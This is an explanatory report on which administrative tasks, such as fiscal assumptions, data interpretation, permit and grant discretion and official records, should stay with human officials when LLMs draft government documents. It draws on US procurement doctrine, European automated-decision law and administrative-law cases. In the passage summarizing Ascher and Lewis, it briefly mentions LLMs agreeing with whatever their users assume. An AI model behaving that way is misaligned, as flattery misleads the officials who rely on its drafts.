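# Which government functions should remain with human officials when AI drafts administrative material

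## What does it mean to reserve a function when AI writes the draft?

Administrative material is the documents governments use to do their work, such as budgets, reports, permits, award letters, rules, minutes, and case files. Officials in many countries now get first drafts of these documents from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text in response to instructions. The officials then read the drafts, make any needed changes, and sign them.

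A reserved function is a task that an identified official must perform personally, even when AI prepares the text around it. For example, a city could let an LLM write every sentence of its budget report but still require the finance director to choose the inflation figure herself. People disagree about which tasks should be reserved, and about whether an official who reads and signs an AI draft has performed the reserved task.

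### How much government text AI drafts

The US federal government keeps the most detailed public count, because its agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number for 2023. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies and reports growth of 105%. The growth rates differ mostly because the 2024 totals differ, with roughly 2,100 uses implied by Brookings' percentages and 1,757 in the other count. FedScoop reported that about 9% of the 2025 uses had ended and that nearly 60% of those with a known stage were pilots or earlier. The counts exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

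The 3,600 figure is close to useless as a measure of drafting, though, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the lists, treats first drafts as too common to itemize. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes "generating first drafts of documents" among twenty everyday uses that an agency may report once, however many of its offices do it. A department where ten thousand people draft with AI can therefore report a single line. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) has such a line in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), which reports that it uses Microsoft 365 Copilot for first drafts and has between 1 and 100 users.

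Licenses and staff surveys give a better, though still rough, sense of scale. GSA (2025), the agency that handles much federal purchasing, described a chatbot available to all its employees for drafting documents and summarizing meeting notes. Horton (2026), in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, reports that Britain's tax authority is rolling out 29,000 licenses for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* reports about the same number across the 67 Australian federal bodies, out of 1,386, that had answered a senator's question. In a British survey that drew 343,961 responses in autumn 2025, 27% of civil servants said AI saved them at least an hour a week; Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, gives a range from 57% in the science and technology department to 6.5% in the Scottish courts service. None of these figures shows how often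 staff use AI to draft decisions rather than, say, tidy emails. The UK government did name one use closer to drafting decisions, at Companies House, the company register, where staff use Copilot to draft responses and update records.

AI use is harder to measure in cities and states. The Roosevelt Institute compared two surveys. In October 2023, mayors put the share of cities using AI at 2%, and in September 2024, more than half of senior workers at all levels of government said they used it regularly. The surveys put different questions to different groups, and both are now old, but part of the gap probably comes from staff who use AI without any formal program. Staff shortages and falling revenue give these governments a clear motive to use AI. State and local governments had twice as many openings as hires in November 2023, and the council president of Williamsport, Pennsylvania, suggested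 using AI for permitting as the city's tax revenue shrank.

Japan has been the most open about how it uses AI for drafting. About 180,000 of its roughly 290,000 general-service national civil servants are taking part in a pilot of Gennai, a closed government AI system. In May 2026, Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto told the upper house of parliament that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving, as Digital Today reported. Staff had used it to produce the draft and then checked the facts, and he had given final approval. The Digital Agency (2026) also demonstrated a Gennai app that helps before drafting starts by taking a plain question and finding relevant past answers to parliament. On October 30, the agency launched a prototype app to support the drafting itself, according to its *Government AI GENAI* page.

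Irish government departments say their staff can use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). However, new Irish guidelines accept AI drafts of public-service reports, The Journal (2025) reported. Northern Ireland's leaders described a different division of work in their reply to *AQW 44967/22-27*, a written question from an Assembly member (McGlone, 2026). They said that AI helps with drafting and refining briefing material, while policy development and legislative drafting stay with civil servants.

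Ireland draws the line by type of document. That makes the rule easy to enforce, but a routine answer to parliament may involve no important choices while a report involves a dozen.

### Inside one report

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues treat each government service that needs a decision as a bundle of tasks, some routine and some not, and ask whether a machine could do each one. A document can be divided into tasks in the same way, and the task is a more useful unit than the whole document.

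An invented city has $2 million for a single drainage grant, and two neighborhoods, Eastside and Millbank, have applied. A staff member gives an LLM the city's complaint log, the engineers' estimates and the grant rules, and asks for a report to the city council. A minute later, the LLM has written ten pages, which end by recommending Eastside. Eight things have happened, or should have happened, between the request and the end of the draft.

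| Step | In the drainage report | What a reader of the finished draft can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Collecting flood complaints, repair bills and cost estimates | The facts that went in, but not the files nobody opened |
| Choosing assumptions | Picking a storm frequency, a life for the pipe, a discount rate | A footnote at best, and often only the total |
| Interpreting data | Taking 340 complaints against 90 to mean that Eastside floods worse | A plain statement of fact |
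| Weighing options | Comparing Eastside with Millbank, and perhaps with clearing old culverts | Only the options that stayed on the list |
| Deciding | Settling on Eastside | The recommendation |
| Giving reasons | Explaining the choice to the council and to Millbank | The reasons, but not whether they produced the choice |
| Writing | Turning all this into sentences | Everything |
| Filing | Keeping the sources, instructions, drafts and edits | Nothing, since it happens outside the document |

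The assumptions are the clearest case of a choice that disappears. Suppose the Eastside drain costs the full $2 million and prevents $150,000 of flood damage a year for 30 years. A dollar of damage avoided decades from now counts for less than a dollar today, so analysts shrink future sums by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. With damage avoided $D$, rate $r$ and $n$ years, the benefit in today's money is

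$$V = D \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}.$$

The drain's benefits are worth about $2.94 million at a 3% discount rate, which is more than the drain costs, but only about $1.86 million at 7%, which is less. The draft may include only the clause "the benefits exceed the costs," with no sign of whether a person chose 3% or the LLM filled it in. A reviewer looking for mistakes will find none, because the arithmetic is right at either rate.

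The complaint figures are also ambiguous. Eastside's 340 calls may mean that flooding was worse there, or that people in Millbank stopped phoning after the city ignored them in earlier years. Writing "Flooding is worst in Eastside" means choosing the first explanation, but the sentence reads like a measurement. The report also leaves out the option of clearing the culverts, so if that would have fixed half the problem for a tenth of the money, a reader would have to think of it unprompted.

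Before AI, a junior planner writing the same report would have made the same choices without pointing them out, and the department head who signed it often would not have known. The difference, if there is one, is that the planner works for the city government, so someone could ask her why she used 3%, though she might not have a good answer. When an LLM writes the draft, it is possible that no one in the city government ever chose that figure.

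### Three ways to divide the work

The council could lawfully fund either neighborhood, so it had discretion, which is the legal power to choose between two or more lawful outcomes. It would have had none if the grant rules had automatically sent the money to the area with the most flooded homes. Councils rarely make every such choice themselves. They often use delegated authority, which is power that the law gives to one body or officer and that the holder lawfully passes to another within set terms. This council may have delegated the decision to its director of public works, but it did not delegate any power to a language model.

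An LLM can fit into this in three ways. In the first, the AI decides, and its output takes effect without a person acting on the individual case. US immigration enforcement came close to this when it used a tool to sort recruits by experience. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical campaign group's list, summarizes an NBC News report that the tool sent people with no police background into a shortened training course because their résumés contained the word "officer." In the second, the AI drafts and a person approves, as with Matsumoto's answer. In the third, a person decides and the AI writes up the decision. For example, the director studies the applications, chooses Eastside, notes her reasons and asks the AI to turn them into five clean pages.

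Most of the dispute is about cases where AI writes the draft and a human approves it. Few people openly defend handing a discretionary decision entirely to software, and regulators at least know to look for it. Using AI to write up a decision that an official has already made also worries few people, though even then an LLM can add a reason the official never had, and she may like it enough to keep it.

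Approval is harder to define because it covers so much. It is usually called having a human in the loop, which means that a person reviews or approves an AI output before it takes effect. Our director might rerun the figures at 7%, call someone in Millbank, and reject the recommendation, in which case she has more or less decided for herself. Or she might read the first page and sign, letting the AI decide under her name. This is rubber-stamping, or approving a draft without examining it. The council may receive identical reports if she ends up backing Eastside in both cases.

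Matsumoto defends the Japanese practice by arguing that time saved on drafting lets staff spend longer on checking. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about how busy people will use the time saved, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes careful checking less likely.

Official categories fit this middle ground badly. For 2024, US agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. For 2025, the test became whether the AI's output was "the principal basis" for an outcome, and 445 uses met it. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that were no longer flagged, more than half of them on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis. An AI draft that an official approves plainly influences the result, but the agency can always say that the principal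 basis was the official's approval.

This point is central to a lawsuit over a $450 million US Army contract. The losing bidder, TRAX International, argues that AI put false statements into the technical evaluation of the bids, according to Federal News Network's August 2026 report, which the Revolving Door Project summarizes. A board evaluated the bids and an official selected the winner. It is disputed whether the board relied on AI and whether the official then simply adopted the board's report. The false statements are so far only alleged, but the complaint that the official adopted the evaluation without examining it doesn't depend on whether every statement in it was true.

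Most of the argument is about four kinds of work. The first is choosing fiscal assumptions, the figures for unknowns such as growth or inflation on which a budget's totals depend. People contest these because nobody can prove a figure right when it is chosen, and a cautious one leads to different spending than a hopeful one. The second is interpreting operational data, the records a public body produces as it works, such as complaints, inspections and response times. The same numbers can support several accounts of what is going on. The third is discretion over permits and grants. Some people mainly want like cases treated alike, which software might do better, while others want someone with the power to make an exception. The fourth is writing official records, which is disputed because courts and auditors use them to learn why an official acted, and an LLM can write a convincing explanation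 for a decision that nobody thought through.

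## What does the law already keep for officials?

The law already reserves some of this work for officials, mostly for reasons older than LLMs. US federal agencies pay private firms to write studies, evaluate bids and help draft rules, and Congress and the White House have spent decades trying to limit what these contractors may do. They use the legal term "inherently governmental function" for work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it. European lawmakers were concerned about computers, and restricted decisions that a machine makes alone. Neither approach fits well when an AI writes a draft and an official signs it.

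### Work that contractors may not do

The fullest account of the US doctrine is the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The office is part of OMB and sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, including defense agencies, according to a correction listed in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012). The office took its definition of an inherently governmental function from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998. It then added two tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014). A function that meets either test is reserved for government employees.

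The nature-of-the-function test covers sovereign powers, such as arresting people, sentencing them to prison or representing the United States in an intergovernmental body. These powers belong to the government regardless of how much discretion the employee has. The office conceded that the test may be of limited value, and it has little bearing on paperwork.

The exercise-of-discretion test matters much more for drafting. A function is inherently governmental if whoever performs it commits the government to one course of action where at least two were open, unless existing policy confines the choice. Policy confines a choice only if it sets a range of acceptable decisions and puts the choice under meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval where necessary. The range can still be too wide to confine anything. In the drainage report, a contractor free to pick any discount rate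 from 3% to 7% would in effect be choosing whether the drain was worth building.

The definition normally leaves out gathering information and giving advice or recommendations. That exclusion alone would allow contractors to write almost any draft, so the Office of Federal Procurement Policy added a limit. A contractor goes too far when its work is "so close to a final agency product" that it effectively preempts the official's decision. An official who approves a contractor's draft must also not act as a "rubber stamp," which happens when the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot judge the draft for itself or consider alternatives. Agencies should also consider whether time pressure restricts an official's power to refuse. The office had consultants in mind, but its guidance also describes well what goes wrong when an official signs an AI draft unread.

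Some support work is "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors may do it, but agencies must first give special consideration to using their own staff. If they hire a contractor, they must limit its discretion, assign enough qualified employees to oversee the work, and identify the contractor's products wherever Congress or the public might mistake them for the government's own. The office recommended classifying the work task by task.

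| Area | What employees must do | What contractors may do under closer oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Determine budget policy, guidance and strategy | Model workloads, find facts, estimate what things should cost |
| Policies and rules | Determine their content and application | Draft documents, analyze options |
| Contract awards | Judge whether prices are reasonable, vote on the selection board, make the award | Prepare the technical evaluation, draft the price memorandum |
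| Grants | Select recipients, approve budget changes, monitor performance | Nothing listed |
| Licenses | Approve licensing actions and inspections | Provide inspection services |
| Answers to Congress and auditors | Draft testimony, replies to letters and responses to audits | Nothing listed |

In almost all the other rows, the lists reserve the decision for employees but let others write the draft. In the last row, employees must write the draft too, probably because in these documents an agency answers for its own conduct to the people who supervise it. Japan has taken the opposite approach, since the answer Gennai drafted for Matsumoto is close to the kind of text a US contractor may not draft. The Irish departments that keep AI away from parliamentary answers are closer to the American position.

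The lists give limited guidance on fiscal assumptions. They reserve budget policy, but not fact-finding, for officials, and an inflation forecast could count as either.

The policy letter creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The binding rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. In the codified text, *Subpart 7.5* (2026), paragraph 7.503(c) lists inherently governmental functions and 7.503(d) lists support work. The lists largely match the policy letter's, but they omit the selection of grant recipients. The interim rewrite that agencies now use, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the same numbers but uses plainer wording. In June 2026, the government proposed making the rewrite permanent, including its changes to Part 7 (Federal Register, 2026). According to *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a guide by the law firm Schwabe,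 the proposal would move this material to subpart 37.3 and keep the standard. Under the same package, any FAR section that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the government renewed it. Congress wrote the definition of inherently governmental functions into law, so the lists of examples seem more likely to expire than the definition.

### Does an LLM count as a contractor?

As worded, the FAR's ban on contracting out work reserved for government employees almost certainly doesn't stop an employee from using an LLM to do it. The ban applies to contracts for services, and the interim text of Part 37, in *FAR Overhaul*, defines a service contract as one that "directly engages the time and effort of a contractor" to perform a task. An agency that subscribes to Copilot is mostly buying software, and an employee who uses it to draft a contract award is, on paper, doing the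 work herself. Someone could fairly argue from the statute's definition that if only employees may perform a function, and an LLM has performed it, then no eligible person has performed it. But because the ban is on contracting the work out, it is hard to see how anyone would enforce that reading.

Under the interim Part 37, an agency generally may not hire outside advisers to evaluate bids for a new contract unless its head has determined that qualified government staff are not readily available. Those provisions do not require the same finding before an employee gives the bids to an LLM. Agencies must also make sure that documents a contractor produces carry a clear mark or disclosure, but the rule does not mention LLM-produced documents.

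The reasons for the doctrine apply to LLMs better than its wording does. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warned that contractors "may not be motivated solely by the public interest" and may be beyond the management controls that apply to employees. The first concern is weaker for software, although the company that sells it has its own interests and might be one of the bidders. The second is at least as strong, because no agency can discipline an LLM or put it under oath. The office's basic policy was that government action should come from the informed, independent judgment of accountable officials. This applies however accurate the adviser is, so even the best consultants could not award a federal contract, and by the same reasoning neither could an LLM that never made an error.

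The problem is worse with software because of its scale. A consultant's report takes weeks and costs money, so an agency commissions a limited number, whereas an LLM can give every department a nearly final draft of everything. The office treated this problem as a hazard of some contracts, but it could become the normal way to work. But an LLM also makes alternatives easier to get. The director of public works could ask for the best case for Millbank and have it in a minute, which few consultants would offer without a larger fee.

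Some agencies already apply the doctrine to AI. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a US Special Operations Command notice telling bidders that AI may summarize their proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff make the final judgments and keep "sole responsibility for all inherently governmental functions." The law firm, which advises contractors, objects that in many competitions the strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award. But the command's division of work is consistent with the policy letter's lists, which also allow a contractor to prepare a technical evaluation.

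The command's tool does not save the reports it generates, so a losing bidder would struggle to find out whether the officials had evaluated the proposals or copied the AI's evaluation. In a case involving the company Salient CRGT, a bidder accused an agency of relying on AI in place of its evaluators, then dropped the argument, apparently because the bidder lacked the information to support it. Timm, a partner at the same firm, reported in the July 2026 article *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that no bid protest on the issue had yet reached a decision on the merits.

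### Decisions by machine in European law

Germany has the clearest rule reserving discretionary decisions for officials. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit) entirely automatically only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is leeway in applying a vague standard, such as whether a candidate is suited to a post.

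Section 35a allows software to issue a permit on its own only if a law authorizes this and every qualifying applicant must receive the permit. The software's accuracy is irrelevant, so even perfect software could not issue a discretionary permit on its own. The section covers only acts issued "entirely" by automated means. Once an official takes a real part in the individual case, the act is no longer fully automated, and the section sets no minimum for how much she must do. It is also an ordinary statute, so the legislature can make other arrangements elsewhere. German tax law, for example, allows automated assessments where nothing in the case calls for an official's attention.

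The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar weakness. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The word "solely" seems to let an organization avoid the rule by adding a person at the end. Europe's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and do not count token involvement.

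The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked for details about the score, SCHUFA withheld some as trade secrets and argued that it only supplied information, while lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny making the decision and the lender could not explain the score, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

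The SCHUFA reasoning about scores extends easily to drafts. Suppose caseworkers sign whatever an LLM recommends on housing benefit in 98 cases out of 100. An applicant would then have a decent argument that the recommendation was the decision, whoever signed the letter. The reasoning also makes it relevant how often officials depart from the draft, which an agency can count. That count needs careful interpretation, because officials who checked every case carefully would also agree 98% of the time with a system that was right 98% of the time.

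The ruling might not cover a draft from an agency's own software, since SCHUFA was an outside company selling credit scores. Article 22 also covers only decisions about individual people, so it would not help Millbank or anyone who objected to the growth forecast in a budget.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these European laws to deal directly with how well people supervise machines. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, and certain systems for policing, migration and the courts. Budgets, ordinary building permits and grants to businesses are not on the list. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. A separate article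 requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules make good oversight possible, but a tired caseworker can still approve a system's output without checking it properly.

Article 6(3) takes some listed systems out of the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Polishing the language of a letter that an official has already written clearly qualifies. Drafting the decision is harder to classify. A draft with a recommended outcome probably does influence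 the result, and the Act's own examples of preparatory work are simpler tasks such as indexing, searching and translating files. But the vendor makes the first assessment itself, and could call the draft preparatory because an official decides afterward.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the maker of a system that screens benefit claims this winter.

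### The American high-impact label

The test for flagging AI in the 2025 inventories comes from memorandum M-25-21, the main US rule written for AI, which OMB's director issued in April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defined a use as high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify with or without human oversight, so under the memorandum's wording, adding an approver does not remove the label. "A principal basis" also allows for more than one, so a draft could qualify even where the official's own judgment mattered too.

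Fifteen categories of AI use are presumed to be high-impact. They include decisions on federal benefits and loans, immigration risk assessments, and the hiring and firing of federal staff. None mentions budgets, rulemaking or contract awards. The category closest to drafting covers translations that are legally binding or directly inform a decision. Agencies can rebut the presumption in writing.

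An agency must test a high-impact AI before using it and write an impact assessment. Someone outside the development team must review the assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the AI, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases." Affected people must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum does not specify what an overseer has to read or check. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and small, short pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. The pilot exemption could matter a lot, because FedScoop found that most uses with a known stage were pilots or at an earlier stage.

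An agency has to follow the special safeguards only when it decides that AI output was a principal basis for a decision, but Vought described the risks more broadly. He said they exist even when AI "merely informs" a decision, and even when the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. He also listed the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible as a source of risk, a concern that would remain even if the AI made no errors.

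Agencies seldom label office tools high-impact. Timm reviewed the civilian inventories published in 2026 and found more than 50 procurement or administrative uses that involved generative AI, AI agents or language processing. Agencies had labeled one of them high-impact, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use for claims adjudication and financial decisions. That is under 2%, compared with about 12% of all uses in the 2025 inventories. The unlabeled uses include a health department tool for "co-drafting technical evaluation documents" and a VA tool for drafting and analyzing procurement documents. The VA reported no independent review, ongoing monitoring or operator training for that tool.

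Timm, who represents contractors in bid disputes, overstates his case when he writes that AI evaluation of bids is undoubtedly high-impact. The memorandum's definition covers effects on such things as civil rights, health and access to critical government services, and a lost contract does not obviously fit. His evidence on how agencies reason is stronger. In a June 2026 report on chat tools in clinical use, the VA's inspector general found that the department had not labeled its VA GPT chatbot high-impact because leaders had equated such tools with a search engine. The inspector general called the analogy flawed, and it is, because a search engine does not normally produce a finished document that needs only a signature.

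### What a signature changes

Suppose an office bound by these rules produced the Eastside drainage report and its director signed it. In Germany, section 35a would not apply, because an official took part. Article 22 would not apply because the applicants are neighborhoods, and the AI Act's high-risk list does not include drainage grants. In a US federal agency, the contractor rules would not cover the LLM. M-25-21 is the most likely to cover the report, since flooding affects public safety, but only if the agency accepted that the draft was a principal basis for the choice.

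When an organization publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, Article 50 of the AI Act generally requires it to disclose that AI generated the text. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Most of these rules apply to decisions made without a person, so an agency can avoid much of their force by adding one, which takes little effort if that person only has to sign. Canada's federal directive is broader because it also covers systems that assist an official, with duties that scale to a system's impact level. The SCHUFA ruling and the US warning about rubber stamps come closest to testing what the person did, but the ruling protects individuals and the warning concerns contractors. For most budgets, data reports and grants to organizations, any duty on the signer to think the matter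 through has to come from older law on how officials make decisions, and proof that she did so depends on her office's records.

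## Must the official who signs have done the reasoning?

Under the older law, officials must give reasons. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Under its arbitrary-and-capricious test, courts strike down agency action that lacks a reasoned basis. An agency therefore has to explain its decision, but it is less clear whether anyone there must first have thought it through. The difference hardly mattered when a convincing explanation took months of work by people who had to understand the subject, but an LLM can now write one in a minute for an official who has no reasons of her own.

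### Dooling's argument

The most direct argument that somebody must do the thinking comes from a law professor at Ohio State University, Bridget Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*. It has four steps:

1. Some officials owe a duty to reason, which is an obligation to think a matter through and not only to issue an acceptable explanation.
2. Writing is one of the main ways people think a matter through.
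3. An official who signs a text that someone else wrote can therefore breach the duty, however good the text is.
4. A human in the loop does not cure the breach, because reviewing a text is a different activity from writing it.

None of these steps depends on AI making mistakes, and a flawless draft would cause the same problem. Dooling also applies them to lobbyists who draft bills, contractors who draft rules and clerks who draft judges' opinions.

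The first step covers fewer officials than it might seem to. In a shorter essay, *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling writes that she was surprised to find regulators under a stronger legal duty to write down their reasons than judges or legislators. Her case is therefore strongest for federal rules, and above all for the preamble, the long explanatory part in which an agency justifies a rule. A city finance director who picks an inflation figure may not have to give anyone a written reason for it. In that case the argument doesn't apply to her, though there may be other reasons to make her choose the figure herself.

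The evidence for the second step comes mostly from judges. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather 2008) describes judges who reach a tentative ruling and then find that it "won't write," because drafting the opinion exposes an error. Richard Posner, a longtime federal appeals judge who wrote his own opinions, thought even heavy editing was no substitute for writing the first draft, because whoever writes it "controls the final product to a degree the editor will not realize." *How Should a Judge Be* (2016) quotes him before defending the opposite model, in which the judge manages clerks like a chief executive.

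This is testimony from people who write for a living, and nobody has measured how often judges discover while writing that they can't justify a ruling. The testimony shows that writing exposes problems, but not that writing is the only way to find them. A director of public works might find the same flaw in the drainage report by arguing over it with two engineers. The evidence supports the claim in Dooling's article that ghostwriting *can* violate the duty. In her essay, she goes further and says that officials with the duty "may not outsource the writing of those reasons without breaching" it. That claim requires a closer link between writing and thinking than she has shown.

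She extends the claim to editing, because a busy person tends to accept a draft's framing. But she concedes that cabinet secretaries need not draft rules themselves, since a rule is the product of the whole agency. She objects to signing work that comes from outside interests, and she counts AI systems among them. So on her account, the signer need not have done the reasoning, provided that someone in the agency did.

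### "The one who decides must hear"

The leading American cases come from a long dispute over stockyard fees. In 1933, the Secretary of Agriculture cut the fees that market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing" before he could do so. The agencies alleged that an acting secretary had heard the arguments, while the Secretary who signed the order had read none of the evidence or briefs and knew only what his employees had told him.

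In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed challengers to try to prove that the Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order without personally considering the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that weighing the evidence "is not an impersonal obligation," and that "the one who decides must hear." The order cited the Secretary's "careful consideration of the entire record," but Hughes refused to treat this as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the statute "by mere assertion." An official's signature on an AI draft is likewise only an assertion that the official considered the evidence.

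Hughes also rejected the argument that a court need only ask whether the evidence supports the findings. He reasoned that courts treat an official's findings as final because they assume that she examined the evidence and reached her conclusions conscientiously. If she did not, they have no reason to defer to her. This holds even when the findings are correct, so it would apply even if an LLM that never made an error wrote them.

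The ruling still allows assistants to investigate, take evidence, and sift and analyze it, as long as the deciding official then appraises it. Hughes also tied the duty to the hearing the statute required, and distinguished the case from "ordinary administration," a category that includes budgets and quarterly data reports.

When the case came back, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The process was unfair because the Secretary had adopted findings drafted by the same subordinates who had run the government's case, and the market agencies never had a chance to see or answer them. Staff drafting was not enough on its own to invalidate the order.

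Then the U.S. Supreme Court made the duty very hard to enforce. The Secretary issued new findings, and a trial court let the market agencies question him at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination." He reasoned that courts do not question judges about their mental processes and that officials deserve the same respect. Since 1941, American officials have had a duty to consider the evidence in these cases, but the losing side has rarely been able to question them about whether they did.

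The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, later applied a weaker form of the duty to ordinary rulemaking, where an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Shippers of small packages complained that staff at the Interstate Commerce Commission had hidden criticism of a cost study from the commissioners. Judge McGowan (1984) wrote that commissioners may leave the detailed reading to staff, but may breach their duty to consider the comments if they rely on "severely skewed staff summaries." Commenters have a right to have their views reach the decision-makers, at least in summary.

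The shippers lost, but the evidence against them would be much weaker today. McGowan relied on a published notice in which the commission acknowledged the criticisms and a final decision that answered each of them. In the early 1980s, somebody had to understand the objections to write those documents, but an LLM can now write both.

### What counts as a reasoned decision

The modern test for agency reasoning comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department's auto-safety agency had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected drivers to detach the belts. It never discussed requiring airbags alone, and the Supreme Court struck down the repeal. Ascher and Lewis quote the Court's standard in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. An agency must "examine the relevant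 data" and "articulate a satisfactory explanation," and it fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem.

Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, make two arguments from this. The first is that LLMs invent facts, agree with whatever their users assume and lose track of long documents, so rules that rely on them will contain the flaws that courts look for. That argument gets weaker as the models improve. The second is that Congress expected agencies to deliberate, so an agency that rubber-stamps an LLM's choice has given up its duty even if the choice is sound.

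*State Farm* only partly supports the second argument. The lack of any discussion of airbags was visible in the agency's written explanation. An LLM told to cover every alternative would have added a competent paragraph about airbags, and the repeal might have survived even if no one at the agency had considered them.

An older rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), supports the argument better. A court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and must ignore better reasons that its lawyers think of later. This rule makes more sense if the stated reasons are supposed to be the ones that moved the agency than if only their quality matters. An LLM can supply the lawyers' reasons on the day of the decision, which would satisfy *Chenery* without serving its purpose. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*,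 add that a staff member who asks an AI system to justify its proposal may have no way to confirm that the justification reflects how the system reached it.

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's use of computer models in setting pollution limits for coal-fired power plants, but insisted that responsibility for the policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer." This doesn't settle whether the official who signs must have done the reasoning, although people sometimes quote it as if it did. Responsibility can mean only taking the blame, and an official can take the blame for something she never thought about. The more useful requirement is that an agency explain a model's assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis extend this to LLMs, arguing that an agency that relies on one for a rule should explain how it chose the model,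 what prompts it used and how it checked the results.

### When no official has reached a conclusion

Australian courts look more directly at the official's own thinking. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) traces their approach to *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 case about a bridge and land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The minister had to consider the public's representations but relied on a summary instead of reading the key ones. Justice Burchett said that the minister had to apply his own mind to them. Justice Kiefel said that a summary would give him only "someone else's view of them." On this reasoning, even a perfectly accurate AI summary would not have been enough.

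Pasquale admits that the rule is hard to apply to a busy minister, and would settle for careful attention to the arguments that could decide the case. His example is *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), which involved more than 700 pages of material. The court inferred from the timing that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on two people's cases, and found this too little for the thought the law required. Since 1941, American courts have been much less willing to draw such inferences.

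Requiring an official to reach a conclusion can also hurt the people the requirement seems to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template system, which generated a letter telling Mr. Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then said that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three appeal judges agreed, holding that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter had been issued without the mental process.

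Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision must change as machines take over some or all of the work of deciding. He also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an agency could issue what looked like a decision and later disown it because of what its officer had or had not been thinking.

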